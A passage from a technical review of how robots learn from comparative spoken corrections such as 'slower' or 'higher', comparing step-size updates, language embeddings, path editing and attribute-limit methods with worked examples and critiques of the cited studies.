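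The numbers in the table also depend on the arbitrary scale of the weights. If the robot starts from the equivalent weights (8, 6), lowering the speed weight by 0.35 gives (7.65, 6), at an angle of 38.1°, and the user would hardly notice. With weights (0.08, 0.06), the same step makes the speed weight negative, and the robot slows as far as it can. A step of 0.35 therefore has a definite effect only once the designer has fixed the scale, for instance by normalising the weights to length 1 after every update or by holding one weight constant.

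Coactive learning avoids the problem of choosing a step size by starting the weights at zero. The weights are then the sum of all feature differences so far, so multiplying every step by ten would multiply all the weights by ten without changing the robot's motion. The step size matters only relative to the weights the robot starts with. As the weight vector grows longer, a step of the same length changes its direction less.

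The update could instead multiply the weight rather than subtract from it. Cutting the speed weight to 56.25% of its value gives the user's proportions whether the robot starts from (0.8, 0.6) or (8, 6). But a positive weight would always stay positive, so the robot could never learn that somebody dislikes speed.

### ChatMPC

Miyaoka, Inoue and Maestre (2025), in *Chat-Driven Reconfiguration of Model Predictive Control*, choose the step size by reacting to overshoots. Their system, ChatMPC, adjusts the parameters of a model predictive controller, which may be weights in its cost or limits on what it may do. An interpreter handles each remark in two stages. First, a language model called Sentence BERT turns the sentence into a list of numbers, and a classifier finds the most similar sentences in a small labelled set. The result is a marker s with −1, 0 or +1 for each parameter. "Too close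 to the vase", for example, gives −1 for the vase parameter and 0 for the toy parameter. The second stage updates each parameter θᵢ:

θᵢ ← θᵢ + sᵢηᵢ

If the marker for a parameter has the opposite sign from the previous one, the interpreter first multiplies that parameter's step size ηᵢ by a number γ between 0 and 1, because a reversal suggests that the last step went too far.

The rule works well on the example with a first step of 0.2 and γ = 0.5. Two corrections of "slower" take the speed weight from 0.8 to 0.6 and then to 0.4, which is slightly too low. When the user then says "faster", the step halves to 0.1 and the weight rises to 0.5. At the next "slower", the step halves again and the weight reaches 0.45, the right value. With a fixed step of 0.2, the weight would have alternated between 0.4 and 0.6 for as long as the user kept correcting it.

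Miyaoka and colleagues prove two convergence results. The first assumes that the user's dissatisfaction is a convex function of the parameters with a single lowest point, and that each remark gives the correct direction for every parameter. The distance to the lowest point then shrinks exponentially with the number of corrections. The second result assumes that the user stays silent once each parameter is within a tolerance ε of its ideal value. After the first overshoot, the number of reversals needed grows only with

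log(η₀/ε) / log(1/γ)

where η₀ is the first step size, and at most 1/γ corrections, rounded up, separate one reversal from the next. (The paper prints the ratio η₀/ε the other way up in effect, which would make the number negative.) With a tolerance of 0.02 in the example, this reasoning guarantees success within ten corrections, including the two before the first overshoot.

The proof assumes a single best point, but a robot learning every weight of a linear reward has none, because any positive multiple of the right weights is equally good. The proof also treats each parameter separately, although the right speed weight depends on the clearance weight. It is 0.45 when the clearance weight is 0.6, and 0.6 when the clearance weight is 0.8. The rule can also miss reversals, because people usually mention one feature at a time. If a user says "slower", then "higher", then "faster", the marker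 for speed goes from −1 to 0 to +1. The rule compares only consecutive markers, so it detects no reversal and does not shrink the step.

The experiments did not test convergence. In the first, a simulated robot drove to a goal past a vase and a toy. One parameter per obstacle limited how fast the robot could approach it, with lower values making the robot more cautious. The researchers ran the robot without a remark, then with "Separate from the vase", and then with "You don't have to be so careful about the toy". In both layouts, the robot kept farther from the vase after the first remark, and after the second it passed closer to the toy while still avoiding the vase. Neither remark reversed an earlier one, so the experiment never used the shrinking step. The stated step size of 2 also makes sense only as a factor, since subtracting 2 from the starting value of 0.4 would give a negative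 limit. Miyaoka and colleagues mention a multiplicative version of the rule, but its factor would have to shrink towards 1 instead of 0.

In the second experiment, a simulated car failed to detect an obstacle that the driver could see. A message such as "obstacle in front!" raised one of three parameters from 0 to 1, which placed a virtual obstacle with a 4-metre radius ahead of the car, to its front left or to its front right. From both starting positions, the car crashed without the message and reached its goal with it. However, the message provides information about the road rather than the driver's preferences.

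Keio University (2026), announcing the journal version of the paper, says Sentence BERT lets computers process "linguistic nuances". The marker discards most of that nuance, since "too close" and "much too close" would both become −1. Larger language models can do the translation instead. Pershing, Stone and colleagues (2026) use one to turn requests such as "speed up the response" into changes to a controller's tuning in drug manufacturing, and Martinez-Baselga, de Groot and colleagues, in *Hey Robot! Personalizing Robot Navigation through Model Predictive Control*, adapt a mobile robot's behaviour in a similar way. A language model can output the size of a change as well as its direction, but the size still has to suit the scale of the controller's weights.

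### Words that change the forecast

*InstructMPC* (Wu, Ai and Li, 2025) leaves the cost weights unchanged and uses language to predict disturbances. A language model receives a description of the situation, such as a note that a conference deadline is near and many people are running experiments. It assigns probabilities to a fixed set of scenarios, each with a typical course of disturbances, and the controller plans for the probability-weighted average of these courses. Once the real disturbances are known, the system adjusts the language model to give the closest scenario a higher probability next time.

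This gives the learner a measured quantity to compare with its prediction, such as the electricity a building used. ChatMPC has no such quantity, because nobody can measure how much less a user wanted speed to count. Wu and colleagues prove that total regret grows no faster than √(T log T) for controllers with linear dynamics, under suitable assumptions about the language model. They tested the system in simulation on a robot following a path in gusty wind and on 500 days of managing a building's battery. It followed the path more closely and bought electricity more cheaply than a controller without forecasts. *Context-Aware Model Predictive Control for Microgrid Energy Management via LLMs* (Wu, Ai and colleagues, 2025) later reported savings on a real microgrid.

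Each group criticises the other's system for lacking guarantees. Wu and colleagues were criticising an earlier version of ChatMPC, and both systems now have theorems, though about different things. InstructMPC has no natural way to use "slower", because the remark doesn't forecast anything. It suits messages like the driver's "obstacle in front!".

### Steps compared with cuts

Each step takes very little computation. In a web-ranking test with noisy feedback, Shivaswamy and Joachims compared their update with a standard ranking method that they retrained on all past feedback each time the data grew by 10%. Their update had lower regret over most of the run and took about 30 minutes, while the standard method took about 20 hours.

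In theory, keeping more information about past feedback should improve learning. Sakaue and colleagues compare methods for a setting in which the user always reveals the best option. Over T rounds, gradient steps have a total regret of order √T, while methods that keep a region of possible weights and use its centre as their guess can achieve order n ln T for n weights. The region needs more constraints every round, and they estimate that the work per round for one such method grows at least as fast as T³. Their own method achieves the n ln T rate without this growth in computation. Besides the weights, it stores an n × n matrix that summarises past feature differences, and it takes shorter steps in directions that earlier feedback has already covered. *Tight Regret Bound for Online Inverse Linear Optimization via Multiscale Matrix Weights* (2026) presents a method that keeps expected total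 regret at order √n however long learning continues, but it may need an enormous number of planning runs per round. None of these rates carries over directly to "slower", because that correction reveals neither the best motion nor a complete feature difference.

Steps handle mistaken corrections better than hard cuts do. If the user in the example wrongly says "faster" at the start, a fixed step of 0.2 raises the speed weight to 1. One "slower" reverses the mistake and the next continues towards the target, whereas a hard cut would have permanently ruled out the right weights. But a robot using fixed steps learns nothing lasting from an overshoot. With a step of 0.6, "slower" takes the speed weight from 0.8 to 0.2, "faster" brings it back to 0.8, and the cycle can repeat forever. With cuts, the same two remarks would narrow the search to weights between those two values. This may be part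 of why cutting needed fewer corrections than an additive update in Jin and colleagues' study.

ChatMPC's step size reflects past overshoots, so mistaken corrections can make it too small. After the false "faster", the first correct "slower" looks like a reversal, so the step halves while the speed weight is still 0.55 too high. The user then has to say "slower" six times to bring the weight past its target, instead of three times with the full step. If false answers keep coming, each reversal shrinks the step again, and the weights can almost stop changing before they reach the values the user wants.

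## A comparative as a preference for an imagined better motion

Standard methods learn a reward from people who watch two motions and pick the better one. A user who says "slower" has seen only one motion, but the remark implies that the user would prefer a slower version. Yang and colleagues have the robot construct this second motion from the user's words and learn from the comparison. In coactive learning, by contrast, the user supplies the improved motion. *Active Reward Learning and Iterative Trajectory Improvement from Comparative Language Feedback* (Hirota, Yang and colleagues, 2025) extends the method so that the robot also chooses which motions to show.

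### A shared space for motions and sentences

The robot first has to learn what a word like "slower" means for its motions. Its training data are pairs of motions, A and B, each with a sentence describing how B differs from A. One neural network turns each motion into a list of numbers φ, its embedding. A second network, a pretrained language model named T5, turns the sentence into a list ψ of the same length. Training adjusts the networks so that ψ points from A towards B, by minimising

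−log σ(ψ · (φ_B − φ_A))

where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + exp(−x)) is the logistic curve that also describes soft cuts. A further term keeps the motion vectors from growing longer than 1 and pulls the sentence vectors towards a length of exactly 1.

Yang and colleagues built the data in two simulators. In Robosuite, an arm picks up a cube that stands near a bottle, and in Meta-World, an arm pushes a button. Controllers trained on randomly weighted rewards produced 448 motions in Robosuite and 324 in Meta-World. The researchers wrote short lists of sentences about five features in Robosuite and three in Meta-World, such as "Move higher" and "Move lower" for height, and used GPT-3.5 to expand the lists to 629 and 660 sentences, respectively. They never gave the networks the feature values, but every sentence described a change in one of these features, so the training did little to make the embedding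 capture anything else a user might care about.

On new motions and sentences, the sentence vector pointed the right way in 84.9% of cases in Robosuite and 82.9% in Meta-World, where guessing would give 50%. When the researchers trained the motion network but not T5, accuracy was 76.3% and 73.4%. Even the better version got roughly one case in six wrong, and in those cases a robot would learn the opposite of what the user meant.

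The vector for "slower" also depends on the training motions. Suppose the embedding were just the two features in the running example, speed and clearance. If these varied independently across the training motions, the best vector for "slower" would be (−1, 0). If the motions were instead spread evenly along the curved edge of what the robot can manage, slower motions would always have more clearance, and the best vector would be about (−0.71, 0.71). The second case is closer to Yang and colleagues' data, since each controller was meant to produce the best motion under some set of weights. A learned vector can therefore include some of the coupling between features that a robot ignores when it only subtracts from the speed weight.

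### Comparing a real motion with an imagined one

When a user comments on a motion, the robot adds the sentence's vector to the motion's vector. The sum, φ + ψ, represents the imagined motion. The robot does not plan this motion or show it to anyone. It looks for a reward r under which the user would prefer the imagined motion to the real one, using the Bradley-Terry model, a common model of choices between two options:

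P(user prefers the imagined motion) = σ(r(φ + ψ) − r(φ))

The robot keeps all the remarks it has heard and trains the reward to make these preferences as probable as possible.

If the reward is linear in the embedding, so that r(φ) = ω · φ for some weights ω, the difference simplifies:

r(φ + ψ) − r(φ) = ω · φ + ω · ψ − ω · φ = ω · ψ

The shown motion has dropped out, so "slower" places the same soft half-space constraint on the weights whatever motion the user saw. With the vector (−0.71, 0.71), it always favours weights that put more on clearance than on speed, which means angles above 45°. This is correct for the user in the example, whose weights are at 53.1°. But a user at 40° would also say "slower" about the robot's motion at 36.9°, and the robot would wrongly infer that this user cares more about clearance than speed.

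Opposite remarks also cancel out. When the robot was narrowing the range of possible angles, "slower" at 36.9° and "faster" at 63.4° showed that the user's weights lay between those two angles. With a linear reward here, the two remarks have opposite vectors, and their combined loss is lowest when ω · ψ is 0. That puts the weights at 45° whichever two motions the user corrected, so the robot can no longer learn how far to go by overshooting.

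Yang and colleagues avoid this by using a neural network for r. The difference in reward can then depend on the motion, so the network can learn that slower is better at 36.9° and faster is better at 63.4°. If ψ were short, each remark would constrain the slope of the reward at the shown motion, but ψ has length 1, which is a large step in a space where no motion's vector should be longer than 1.

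| Shown motion | Remark | Imagined motion | User's reward, shown | User's reward, imagined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.80, 0.60) | "slower" | (0.09, 1.31) | 0.96 | 1.10 |
| (0.45, 0.89) | "faster" | (1.15, 0.19) | 0.98 | 0.84 |

Neither imagined motion is possible, because speed and clearance can't exceed 1. The second is also worse than the shown motion under the user's true weights, although "faster" was the right correction. The network therefore has to learn false rewards for impossible motions, and its ranking of the possible ones depends on how it interpolates. Only experiments can show how well this works.

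The fixed length also makes degree words hard to represent. "A bit slower" and "much slower" should have vectors of different lengths, but training pulls both lengths towards 1. The training sentences didn't distinguish degrees either. Meta-World's list includes both "Move faster" and "Make sure to go much faster, rather than slower", and either could describe any pair in which B was faster, even slightly. *What Can One Sentence Fix?* cites this line of work as showing that comparative language conveys direction, and sets its own sizes for "slightly" and "much" by hand.

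In *TacStyle*, Robledo, Torres Galaz and colleagues (2026) instead train an encoder to place motions in a space where the distance between two motions is proportional to how much they differ. They tell a language model what the two ends of the range mean, such as the gentlest and firmest wiping, and it chooses a position for a request like "apply a bit more pressure than before". This method selects a motion style directly, without learning a reward.

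### Why the user chose this remark

Someone who tells a kitchen robot to move farther from the stove could have commented on its speed or height instead. Yang and colleagues infer that moving away from the stove would probably help more than the other changes. They add a second loss, which compares the imagined motion with the one that a different remark would have produced:

P(user prefers the change they named) = σ(r(φ + ψ) − r(φ + ψ′))

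Here ψ′ is the vector of another sentence from the robot's list. The robot samples several such sentences for each remark and averages the losses.

A user's choice of remark can carry more information than a choice between two motions, which gives at most one bit. With five features and two directions for each, a user can make ten kinds of remark, so one remark could give up to 3.3 bits. Bıyık's *Training Robots with Natural and Lightweight Human Feedback* gives the example of a person who comments on the size of dessert slices but not the amount of syrup, and so reveals something about which of the two matters to them.

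What the second loss adds depends on the alternative sentence. If it is a paraphrase, the two vectors are almost equal and the robot learns almost nothing. If it is the opposite remark and the reward is linear, the difference is 2ω · ψ, which repeats the first loss more strongly. Only sentences about other features add new information. For example, if the vector is (0, 1) for "higher" and (1, 0) for "faster", and the user in the example says "higher", the second loss correctly favours a clearance weight above the speed weight. But if the robot had shown its slowest and highest motion, the same user would have said "faster", and a robot with a linear reward would have wrongly learned that speed matters more.

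The feature that most needs changing may not be the one with the largest weight. Basu and colleagues' model of feature questions accounts for both the weight and how much the feature differs between the motions. A neural reward can partly separate a feature's need for change from its weight, since its comparison of the two imagined motions can depend on the motion shown.

Other research suggests that this kind of inference can help or hurt. Sumers and colleagues' best shape-collecting learner used a crude version of it, lowering the weights of unmentioned features. In their later work on instructions and descriptions, reasoning about why a speaker chose an utterance helped considerably with instructions but slightly reduced the average reward with descriptions. *Inferring Rewards from Language in Context* (2022) models speakers who sometimes describe their reward and sometimes refer to an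 action. Adding such reasoning to the part of the model that describes rewards did not improve results.

The inference depends on a correct model of the speaker. In *Linguistic communication as (inverse) reward design* (2022), the listener has to judge the speaker's horizon, meaning how far ahead the speaker is thinking. A listener that assumed too long a horizon overgeneralised and did worse than one that took the words literally. Treating the horizon as unknown made the listener more cautious and avoided the problem.

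### Simulated speakers

Testing the method in simulation also requires a model of what people say. *Optimizing Robot Behavior via Comparative Language Feedback*, an earlier workshop paper by the same group (Tien, Yang and colleagues, 2024), proposed the imagined motion as future work. Its simulated user mentioned whichever feature differed most from its value in the best motion, regardless of the weights. In the running example, speed and clearance are both 0.2 away, so this user would have no reason to mention one rather than the other. The paper noted that learning rewards would require a model of which feature people choose to talk about.

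Yang and colleagues' simulated user takes the weights into account:

P(feature f) ∝ exp(w_f × (value of f in the best motion − value of f in the shown motion))

In the example, the product is 0.6 × (0.6 − 0.8) = −0.12 for speed and 0.8 × (0.8 − 0.6) = 0.16 for clearance. The user therefore talks about clearance with probability 0.57 and speed with probability 0.43. The formula makes simulated users less likely to mention a feature they like but have too much of, as with speed here. If the formula used the absolute values of the products, the two probabilities would be almost equal, at 0.51 and 0.49.

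The formula also has no separate parameter for how noisy the speaker is, so the assumed noise depends on the scale of the features. If the features in the example were summed over ten identical time steps, both products would be ten times larger, and the formula would give a 94% probability that the user mentions clearance. Yang and colleagues sum features over a whole motion, which lasts 500 steps in their simulations.

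With these simulated speakers, the robot learned rewards faster from remarks than from choices between two random motions, in both Robosuite and Meta-World. Training with both losses also worked better than training with either one alone. However, the simulated speaker favours remarks that would bring a large improvement, which is close to what the second loss assumes. The comparison therefore shows that the second loss helps when speakers have this habit, but not that real people have it. Abi Nader and colleagues found a difference between simulated and real speakers when they tested QuickLAP. In simulation, where each remark corresponded to a feature, language alone did nearly as well as language combined with steering, but their human participants often gave inconsistent or underspecified remarks.

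### Improving a motion without learning a reward

The shared space also lets a robot respond to a remark without learning a reward. The robot searches a fixed set of motions for one whose difference from the shown motion best matches the remark's vector. Yang and colleagues ran 100 simulated tests of this method, each with 15 rounds. The motions improved but did not reach the best available, because the robot treated each remark separately and could keep cycling among good motions.

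The scoring rule helps explain the loops. It takes the dot product of ψ with the difference between the motions and divides by the lengths of the two motions' vectors. If all the motions' vectors have the same length, the rule picks the motion that goes farthest in the named direction. In the running example, "slower" would take the robot to speed 0. The user would then probably say "faster", which would take it to full speed, and so on. Reward learning can escape such a loop because it uses all the remarks together, provided that the reward is flexible enough to fit both "slower" and "faster".

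Tien and colleagues expected that correcting one feature might make another worse. They saw no such decline in their simulations, but thought this was probably because the robot had only 22 motions to choose from.

### Ten people and a spoon

Yang and colleagues then tested the method with ten people and a real robot arm, which had to take a spoon from a wall hook without passing over a pan on the stove. They trained the shared space on 321 motions and 496 sentences about speed, distance from the pan and success in picking up the spoon. Participants gave feedback on a separate set of 32 motions.

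In the first part, participants typed corrections until they were satisfied or had given ten. They generally rated the experience favorably, but the distribution of the number of corrections they needed had two peaks. Yang and colleagues suspect that the set of motions did not include the one some participants wanted.

The second part compared language with choices between two motions. Each participant answered 20 queries of each type about random motions, and after every five, rated the motion that the learned reward put first. Half the participants started with language and half with comparisons. Averaged over the questions in the final survey, scores were 23.9% higher for language. Ratings of the chosen motions were also higher overall, and this difference was statistically significant. Participants could also mark each method as satisfactory in several respects:

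| Satisfactory in | Language | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Time efficiency | 9 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
| Convenience | 6 of 10 | 8 of 10 |
| Adaptability | 8 of 10 | 3 of 10 |

Clicking on the better motion is easier than composing a sentence, which probably explains the result for convenience. Language queries still took 11.3% less time on average, including typing, because participants watched one motion instead of two and didn't have to decide between similar ones. Their times varied more, however, and some people wrote long sentences. Bıyık describes learning from language as almost twice as fast in wall-clock time. If each query takes 11.3% less time, the robot would also need about 44% fewer queries to halve the total time.

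The ratings for language fell between the fifth and tenth queries. Yang and colleagues suggest that the early ratings may have been too high by chance, because there were so few participants. People may also have been more lenient at first, when they had watched only five motions with the language method, rather than the ten they had watched with the comparison method.

The task left little room for personal preference. Participants were told to aim for a successful pick-up and to avoid the pan, so they could freely choose only one of the three features, speed. They were also given examples of suitable remarks, such as "avoid the pan better". They rated their own experience with machine learning at 4.1 out of 5 on average, so they were not typical users. The results show that the method can work with people's own sentences when the features are few and familiar. Hirota and colleagues note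 that it is limited to objects seen in training, and that people also say things like "Be careful around that stove", which does not specify a feature to increase or decrease.

### Choosing which motion to show

In these comparisons, the robot picked motions at random, and some of them will have drawn remarks it could have predicted. Hirota and colleagues have the robot choose the motion that should teach it the most about the reward. Before showing a motion, it estimates

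expected information = H(remark) − average H(remark, if the weights were known)

where H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. The first term is large when the robot can't predict what the user will say. The second is large when even someone who knew the user's weights couldn't predict it, perhaps because several remarks would be equally apt. A good motion is one on which different users would disagree but each would know what to say.

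Suppose the robot in the running example assigns equal probability to the user's weights being at 40° and at 70°. If it shows the motion at 20°, the user would say "slower" in either case, so the robot learns nothing. If it shows the motion at 55°, a user at 40° would say "faster" and a user at 70° would say "slower", so the answer gives the robot one bit of information.

To make this estimate, the robot needs its own model of what users say. Hirota and colleagues assume a linear reward whose weights and motion vectors all have a length of about 1. As in the running example, the vector of the best motion then equals the weights, and they take

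P(remark) ∝ ψ · (ω − φ)

The better a remark matches the difference between the shown motion and the user's best one, the more likely the user is to make it. In the example, this difference is (−0.2, 0.2). If "slower" is (−1, 0) and "higher" is (0, 1), both score 0.2 and are equally likely. "Faster" scores −0.2, so the formula gives valid probabilities only if the robot leaves out remarks with negative scores.

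The reward is linear here too, but the shown motion does not cancel out as it does in the first loss. "Slower" has a positive score only if the user's best speed is below the one shown. The boundary therefore passes through the shown motion, much as in Jin and colleagues' cuts, and the robot can learn an amount, such as the user's best speed, from opposite remarks like "slower" and "faster".

In simulation, choosing motions this way led to faster learning than showing random ones. It did about as well as established methods that have to train several networks and look for motions on which the networks' outputs differ. Hirota and colleagues then ran a study with another ten people, who each gave 20 remarks on chosen motions and 20 on random ones. Survey scores averaged 8.31% higher for the chosen motions. Ratings of the resulting behaviour were also somewhat higher, but that difference could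 easily have been due to chance.

The robot had little to choose from in the study, because there were again only 32 motions. If no motion was repeated within a round, two random selections of 20 would share 12 or 13 motions on average, and never fewer than eight. The simulations, by contrast, used 50 queries and hundreds of motions. A larger set might show a clearer benefit for real users, but nobody has yet tested this with comparative remarks.

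*Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) goes further by telling users what the robot is unsure about. The robot asks people to choose between motions, targets its questions at features that earlier input left unresolved, and explains which features to attend to. In simulations with few queries, targeting the questions improved on standard active learning by up to 30.8%. In a user study, the targeted questions and the explanations each helped people teach the right reward, and combining them helped more.

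Explanations like these would be harder to combine with Yang and colleagues' second loss. If the robot asks a user to watch its speed and the user says "slower", the user's choice of topic is no longer good evidence that speed matters more to them than clearance. The robot could still learn from the direction of the correction, but it would have to account for having prompted the topic.

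## A comparative as a request about this motion, not about the weights

A person who says "slower" has asked only for a change to one motion in one scene. Cuts, steps and imagined comparisons all treat the word as evidence about the robot's reward, so the robot's designer has to assume that the person would want the same change on another day, with another object on another table.

The assumption can easily be wrong. Someone may say "slower" because the cup the robot is carrying is full, and the next cup may be half empty. Someone may say "lower" because the gripper is closing just above a bowl and is about to miss it, even if they have no preference about height. *Distilling and Retrieving Generalizable Knowledge for Robot Manipulation via Language Corrections* (2023) tests four kinds of knowledge that a robot might take from spoken corrections: the user's preferences, the feasibility of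 plans, common sense and facts about the scene. Of these, only the user's preferences belong in feature weights.

If the robot treats a lasting preference as a passing request, the user has to repeat it. But if it treats a passing request as a lasting preference and updates the weights, all its later motions change until somebody notices. *Learning Human Objectives from Sequences of Physical Corrections* (2021) contrasts learning with shared control, in which a person can correct a motion temporarily but the robot's long-term behaviour stays the same. A temporary correction would be right for the user with the full cup.

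### Editing the path

*ExTraCT* (Yow, Garg and colleagues, 2024) edits the robot's existing path and has no reward to update. It first lists the changes it could make in the current scene: moving the path closer to or farther from each object, or shifting it up, down, left, right, forward or back. Each change comes with a few stock phrases, such as "Move higher". A language model converts the user's sentence and all these phrases into lists of numbers, and the system picks the change whose phrase is most similar to the user's sentence. If even the best match is poor, the system can alert the user instead of guessing.

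The system then moves the points along the path:

new path = old path + s × F

F gives each point a direction to move in, and s sets the size of the edit. For "farther from the bowl", only points within a set radius of the bowl move, and they move directly away from it. For "higher", every point moves. The size is always 1, so "a bit higher" and "a lot higher" have the same effect. Finally, an optimiser adjusts the path to suit the arm's physical limits.

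Yow and colleagues compared their system with LaTTe, a neural network trained to produce the new path directly from the old path, the sentence and the objects. They used 65,261 examples from LaTTe's dataset and ran two user studies.

| Edits in the right direction | ExTraCT | LaTTe |
|---|---|---|
| Dataset: distance from an object | 86% | 53% |
| Dataset: up, down, left and so on | 92% | 93% |
| Simulated scenes, 15 people | 88% | 56% |
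| Real arm, 5 people | 98% | 67% |

In the simulated scenes, participants preferred ExTraCT's path after 85.5% of corrections. The accuracy figures count an edit of any size as correct if it is in the right direction, so they don't show whether the system moved the path by the amount people wanted.

All of ExTraCT's errors on the dataset came from matching a sentence to the wrong change. The language model gave "Stay closer to the Egyptian cat" and "Stay further away from the Egyptian cat" a similarity score of 0.91, slightly higher than the score for a real paraphrase that began with "Walk a lot further away". Of the 27 failures in the simulated scenes, 12 came from sentences describing a change that was not on the system's list, 10 from sentences describing two changes at once, and 5 from wrong matches. An error of this kind spoils one path, and the user can see it immediately.

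The researchers left speed out of these tests and added it only in a demonstration with a feeding robot. In the running example, cutting only the speed would leave the user worse off, because they benefit only if the robot uses the freed room to rise. The user would also have to say "higher".

Even when a remark concerns only one motion, the robot has to decide how much of that motion to change. Maurya, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) note in *OVITA* that one user might say "Stay at a larger distance from the cup" and mean only the nearby points, while another might mean the whole path. In their system, a language model writes a short program that edits the path, and the user can then comment on the result. These comments also turned out to be ambiguous, since they could refer to the original path or the edited one, so the user selects "original" or "current". In a study with 30 people, the system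 succeeded 81.4% of the time and did better than ExTraCT and LaTTe, but it took about 12 seconds per edit, compared with 0.4 for ExTraCT.

### Correcting a policy that doesn't learn

Many newer robots run a vision-language-action policy, a large neural network that turns camera images and an instruction directly into movements. Such a policy has no list of feature weights to adjust. *What Can One Sentence Fix?* examines which of these policies' failures a spoken correction could repair without changing the network. The researchers ran two policies, OpenVLA-OFT and π0.5, on 90 simulated tasks and sorted the instructions each policy failed.

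| Type of failure | OpenVLA-OFT | π0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Misunderstood the task, such as which bowl is "the middle bowl" | 47% | 50% |
| Picked the wrong object | 25% | 22% |
| Had the right target but moved too far, too little or too weakly | 23% | 22% |
| Gave up after the first step | 5% | 7% |

A comparative can help only when the robot has the right target and plan but gets an amount wrong. For example, if the robot is reaching for the wrong bowl, saying "lower" will not make it choose a different one.

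For these failures, a person watches one failed attempt and writes a sentence such as "Move down more in 1 to 2 seconds". A language model extracts the direction, a rough size and the time window. The system adds a small offset to the policy's movements during that window, and then the policy continues without it.

In simulation, retrying with a correction recovered 65 of 139 failures on tasks the policy had trained on and 33 of 328 on new ones. The study did not compare this with plain retries, so some of these recoveries may have been luck. The results were clearer on a real robot arm. After the researchers moved its base, corrections raised its success at picking up and placing a familiar object from 10 out of 30 to 30 out of 30 in each of two conditions. With a new object, success rose from 2 to 24. Success at folding a shirt and stacking boxes was 0 out of 30 with or without a correction.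 The researchers wrote all the corrections themselves, so it is unclear how well other people's corrections would work.

If the robot had treated "down" as a preference, it would have learned to value low motions, but the person only wanted a successful grasp. A correction could still be useful for more than one motion. On the real arm, one sentence was enough for ten trials because the robot kept missing in the same way. But reuse could do harm when the motion didn't need correcting. When the researchers replayed a correction for putting a mug in a microwave on all 50 attempts at the task, it fixed 5 of the 9 failures but made 8 of the 41 successes fail.

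### "Slower" as a limit on the wanted speed

A robot can also learn something lasting from "slower" without learning weights, if it assumes the user has a target speed in mind. "Slower" at speed 0.8 then means only that the target is below 0.8. If the user next says "faster" at 0.45, the target lies between 0.45 and 0.8. The robot doesn't have to assume anything about how the user weighs speed against clearance, though a reward that peaks at the target speed could express the same preference.

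*WhittleSearch* (Kovashka, Parikh and Grauman, 2015) applies this reading to image search. Someone looking for shoes sees some pictures and says how the wanted shoe differs from one of them, for example that it is less shiny. The system has already learned from people's judgments about pairs of pictures to estimate how shiny, formal or high-heeled each shoe is. If the wanted shoe has a shininess of 0.5 and the picture 0.6, "less shiny" favours all the shoes below 0.6. The user can set both an upper and a lower limit on heel height by commenting on one very high heel and one low heel.

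The system combines the remarks by multiplying probabilities:

P(image is relevant) = P(it satisfies remark 1) × P(it satisfies remark 2) × …

Each probability follows a logistic curve, like the soft cuts described earlier, because the estimates of shininess and other attributes are imperfect. A version that discarded every image on the wrong side of a limit lost the wanted image in about 93% of searches. The system also keeps all the remarks, so it avoids the loops that can trap a robot responding to each remark separately.

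Kovashka and colleagues compared these remarks with simply marking pictures as similar or dissimilar to the wanted one. With a mix of close and distant pictures to comment on, the remarks gave better rankings for shoes (0.40 against 0.27, where 1 is perfect) and outdoor scenes (0.52 against 0.32). For faces, similarity judgments did slightly better, at 0.64 against 0.58. The system took 12 rounds on average to bring the wanted shoe into the top 40 when it asked about a well-chosen picture and attribute, and 21 when it asked about its current best guess. A robot that waits for people to correct its best motion is like the system asking about its best guess.

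WhittleSearch uses the same scale of shininess whichever shoe the user comments on. Winn and Muresan (2018), in *‘Lighter’ Can Still Be Dark*, argue that a fixed scale is too rigid for colours. A lighter navy blue is still dark, and darkening teal requires a different mixture of red, green and blue from darkening pink. Their neural network takes a reference colour and a comparative and produces an arrow that starts at the reference. Any colour along the arrow fits the comparative. They built the training data from the names people had given to colours, so "blue" and "light blue" together gave an example of "lighter".

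Robot motions depend on the starting point in the same way. Along the edge of what the example robot can do, the arrow for "slower" points in the direction (−0.6, 0.8) from speed 0.8, but (−0.89, 0.45) from speed 0.45. The arrow also shows what else should change, which a limit on speed doesn't. Winn and Muresan also trained the arrow's length to match the typical distance to the target, since people use comparatives for fairly small differences. Similarly, someone who says "slower" at 0.8 probably doesn't want a speed of 0.1.

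Directions are harder to learn than limits, however. Winn and Muresan measured accuracy on a scale where 1 means the correct direction and 0 means perpendicular to it. Their network scored 0.68 when it had seen both the word and the name of the reference colour in training. The score fell to 0.40 for new reference colours and to −0.21 when the word was also new.

### The new-scene test

In the original scene, the robot can't tell from "slower" and "faster" whether the user has weights or a wanted speed. The best speed equals the speed weight when the weight vector is scaled to length 1, so ruling out speeds above 0.8 rules out the same possibilities as ruling out angles below 36.9°. The same is true of every later correction. On either reading, a robot that had learned the exact answer would move at speed 0.6 with clearance 0.8.

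The two readings give different results when the scene changes. Under the low shelf from the earlier example (speed² + 4 × clearance² ≤ 1), clearance can be at most 0.5.

| What the robot learned | Speed | Clearance |
|---|---|---|
| Weights of 0.6 and 0.8 | 0.83 | 0.28 |
| A wanted speed of 0.6 | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| A wanted speed of 0.6 and a wanted clearance of 0.8 | 0.50 | 0.43 |

With learned weights, the robot speeds up because gaining each unit of clearance now means giving up more speed. With a target speed, it stays at 0.6 and accepts whatever clearance that speed allows. If it has also learned a target clearance of 0.8, it can't meet both targets. The last row shows the closest motion it can manage, which is slower than before. Choosing the closest motion treats a miss of 0.1 in speed the same as a miss of 0.1 in clearance. A robot with several targets still needs something like weights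 to decide which target to miss by more.

An experiment could test these predictions with people. Participants would first correct the robot in the open scene until they were satisfied. The experimenters would then add the shelf and show a motion at speed 0.7 with clearance 0.36. Someone with the weights in the table should say "faster", while someone who wants a speed of 0.6 should say "slower". Participants would have to choose their own preferred motion at the start, because showing them the behaviour to aim for, as Bajcsy and colleagues did, could give them a target.

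The shelf would also have to make a large difference. For a user with these weights, the motion at speed 0.83 has a reward only 0.04 higher than the motion at 0.6. On the logistic curve with a sharpness of 5, the user would choose the faster motion 55% of the time. If the shelf were low enough to limit clearance to 0.25, the weights would predict a speed of 0.95, and the user would choose it over 0.6 about 64% of the time. Even then, the experiment would need many choices from each person or many participants.

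The answer may depend on the task, so the experiment should include several. Someone being fed with a spoon probably wants a certain pace wherever the table is, but someone waiting for a delivery may accept more speed when there is less to gain from caution.

### Why remember a correction?

Supporters of reward learning reply that people have to repeat corrections that the robot forgets. *Physical Interaction as Communication* (2021) tests this with pushes instead of words. In one simulation, a robot carried coffee over a laptop while a simulated person kept pushing the robot away from it. When the robot updated its weights after each push, it avoided the laptop on its own after four corrections. When it only bent its path in the direction of each push, the person had to make more corrections and use more effort.

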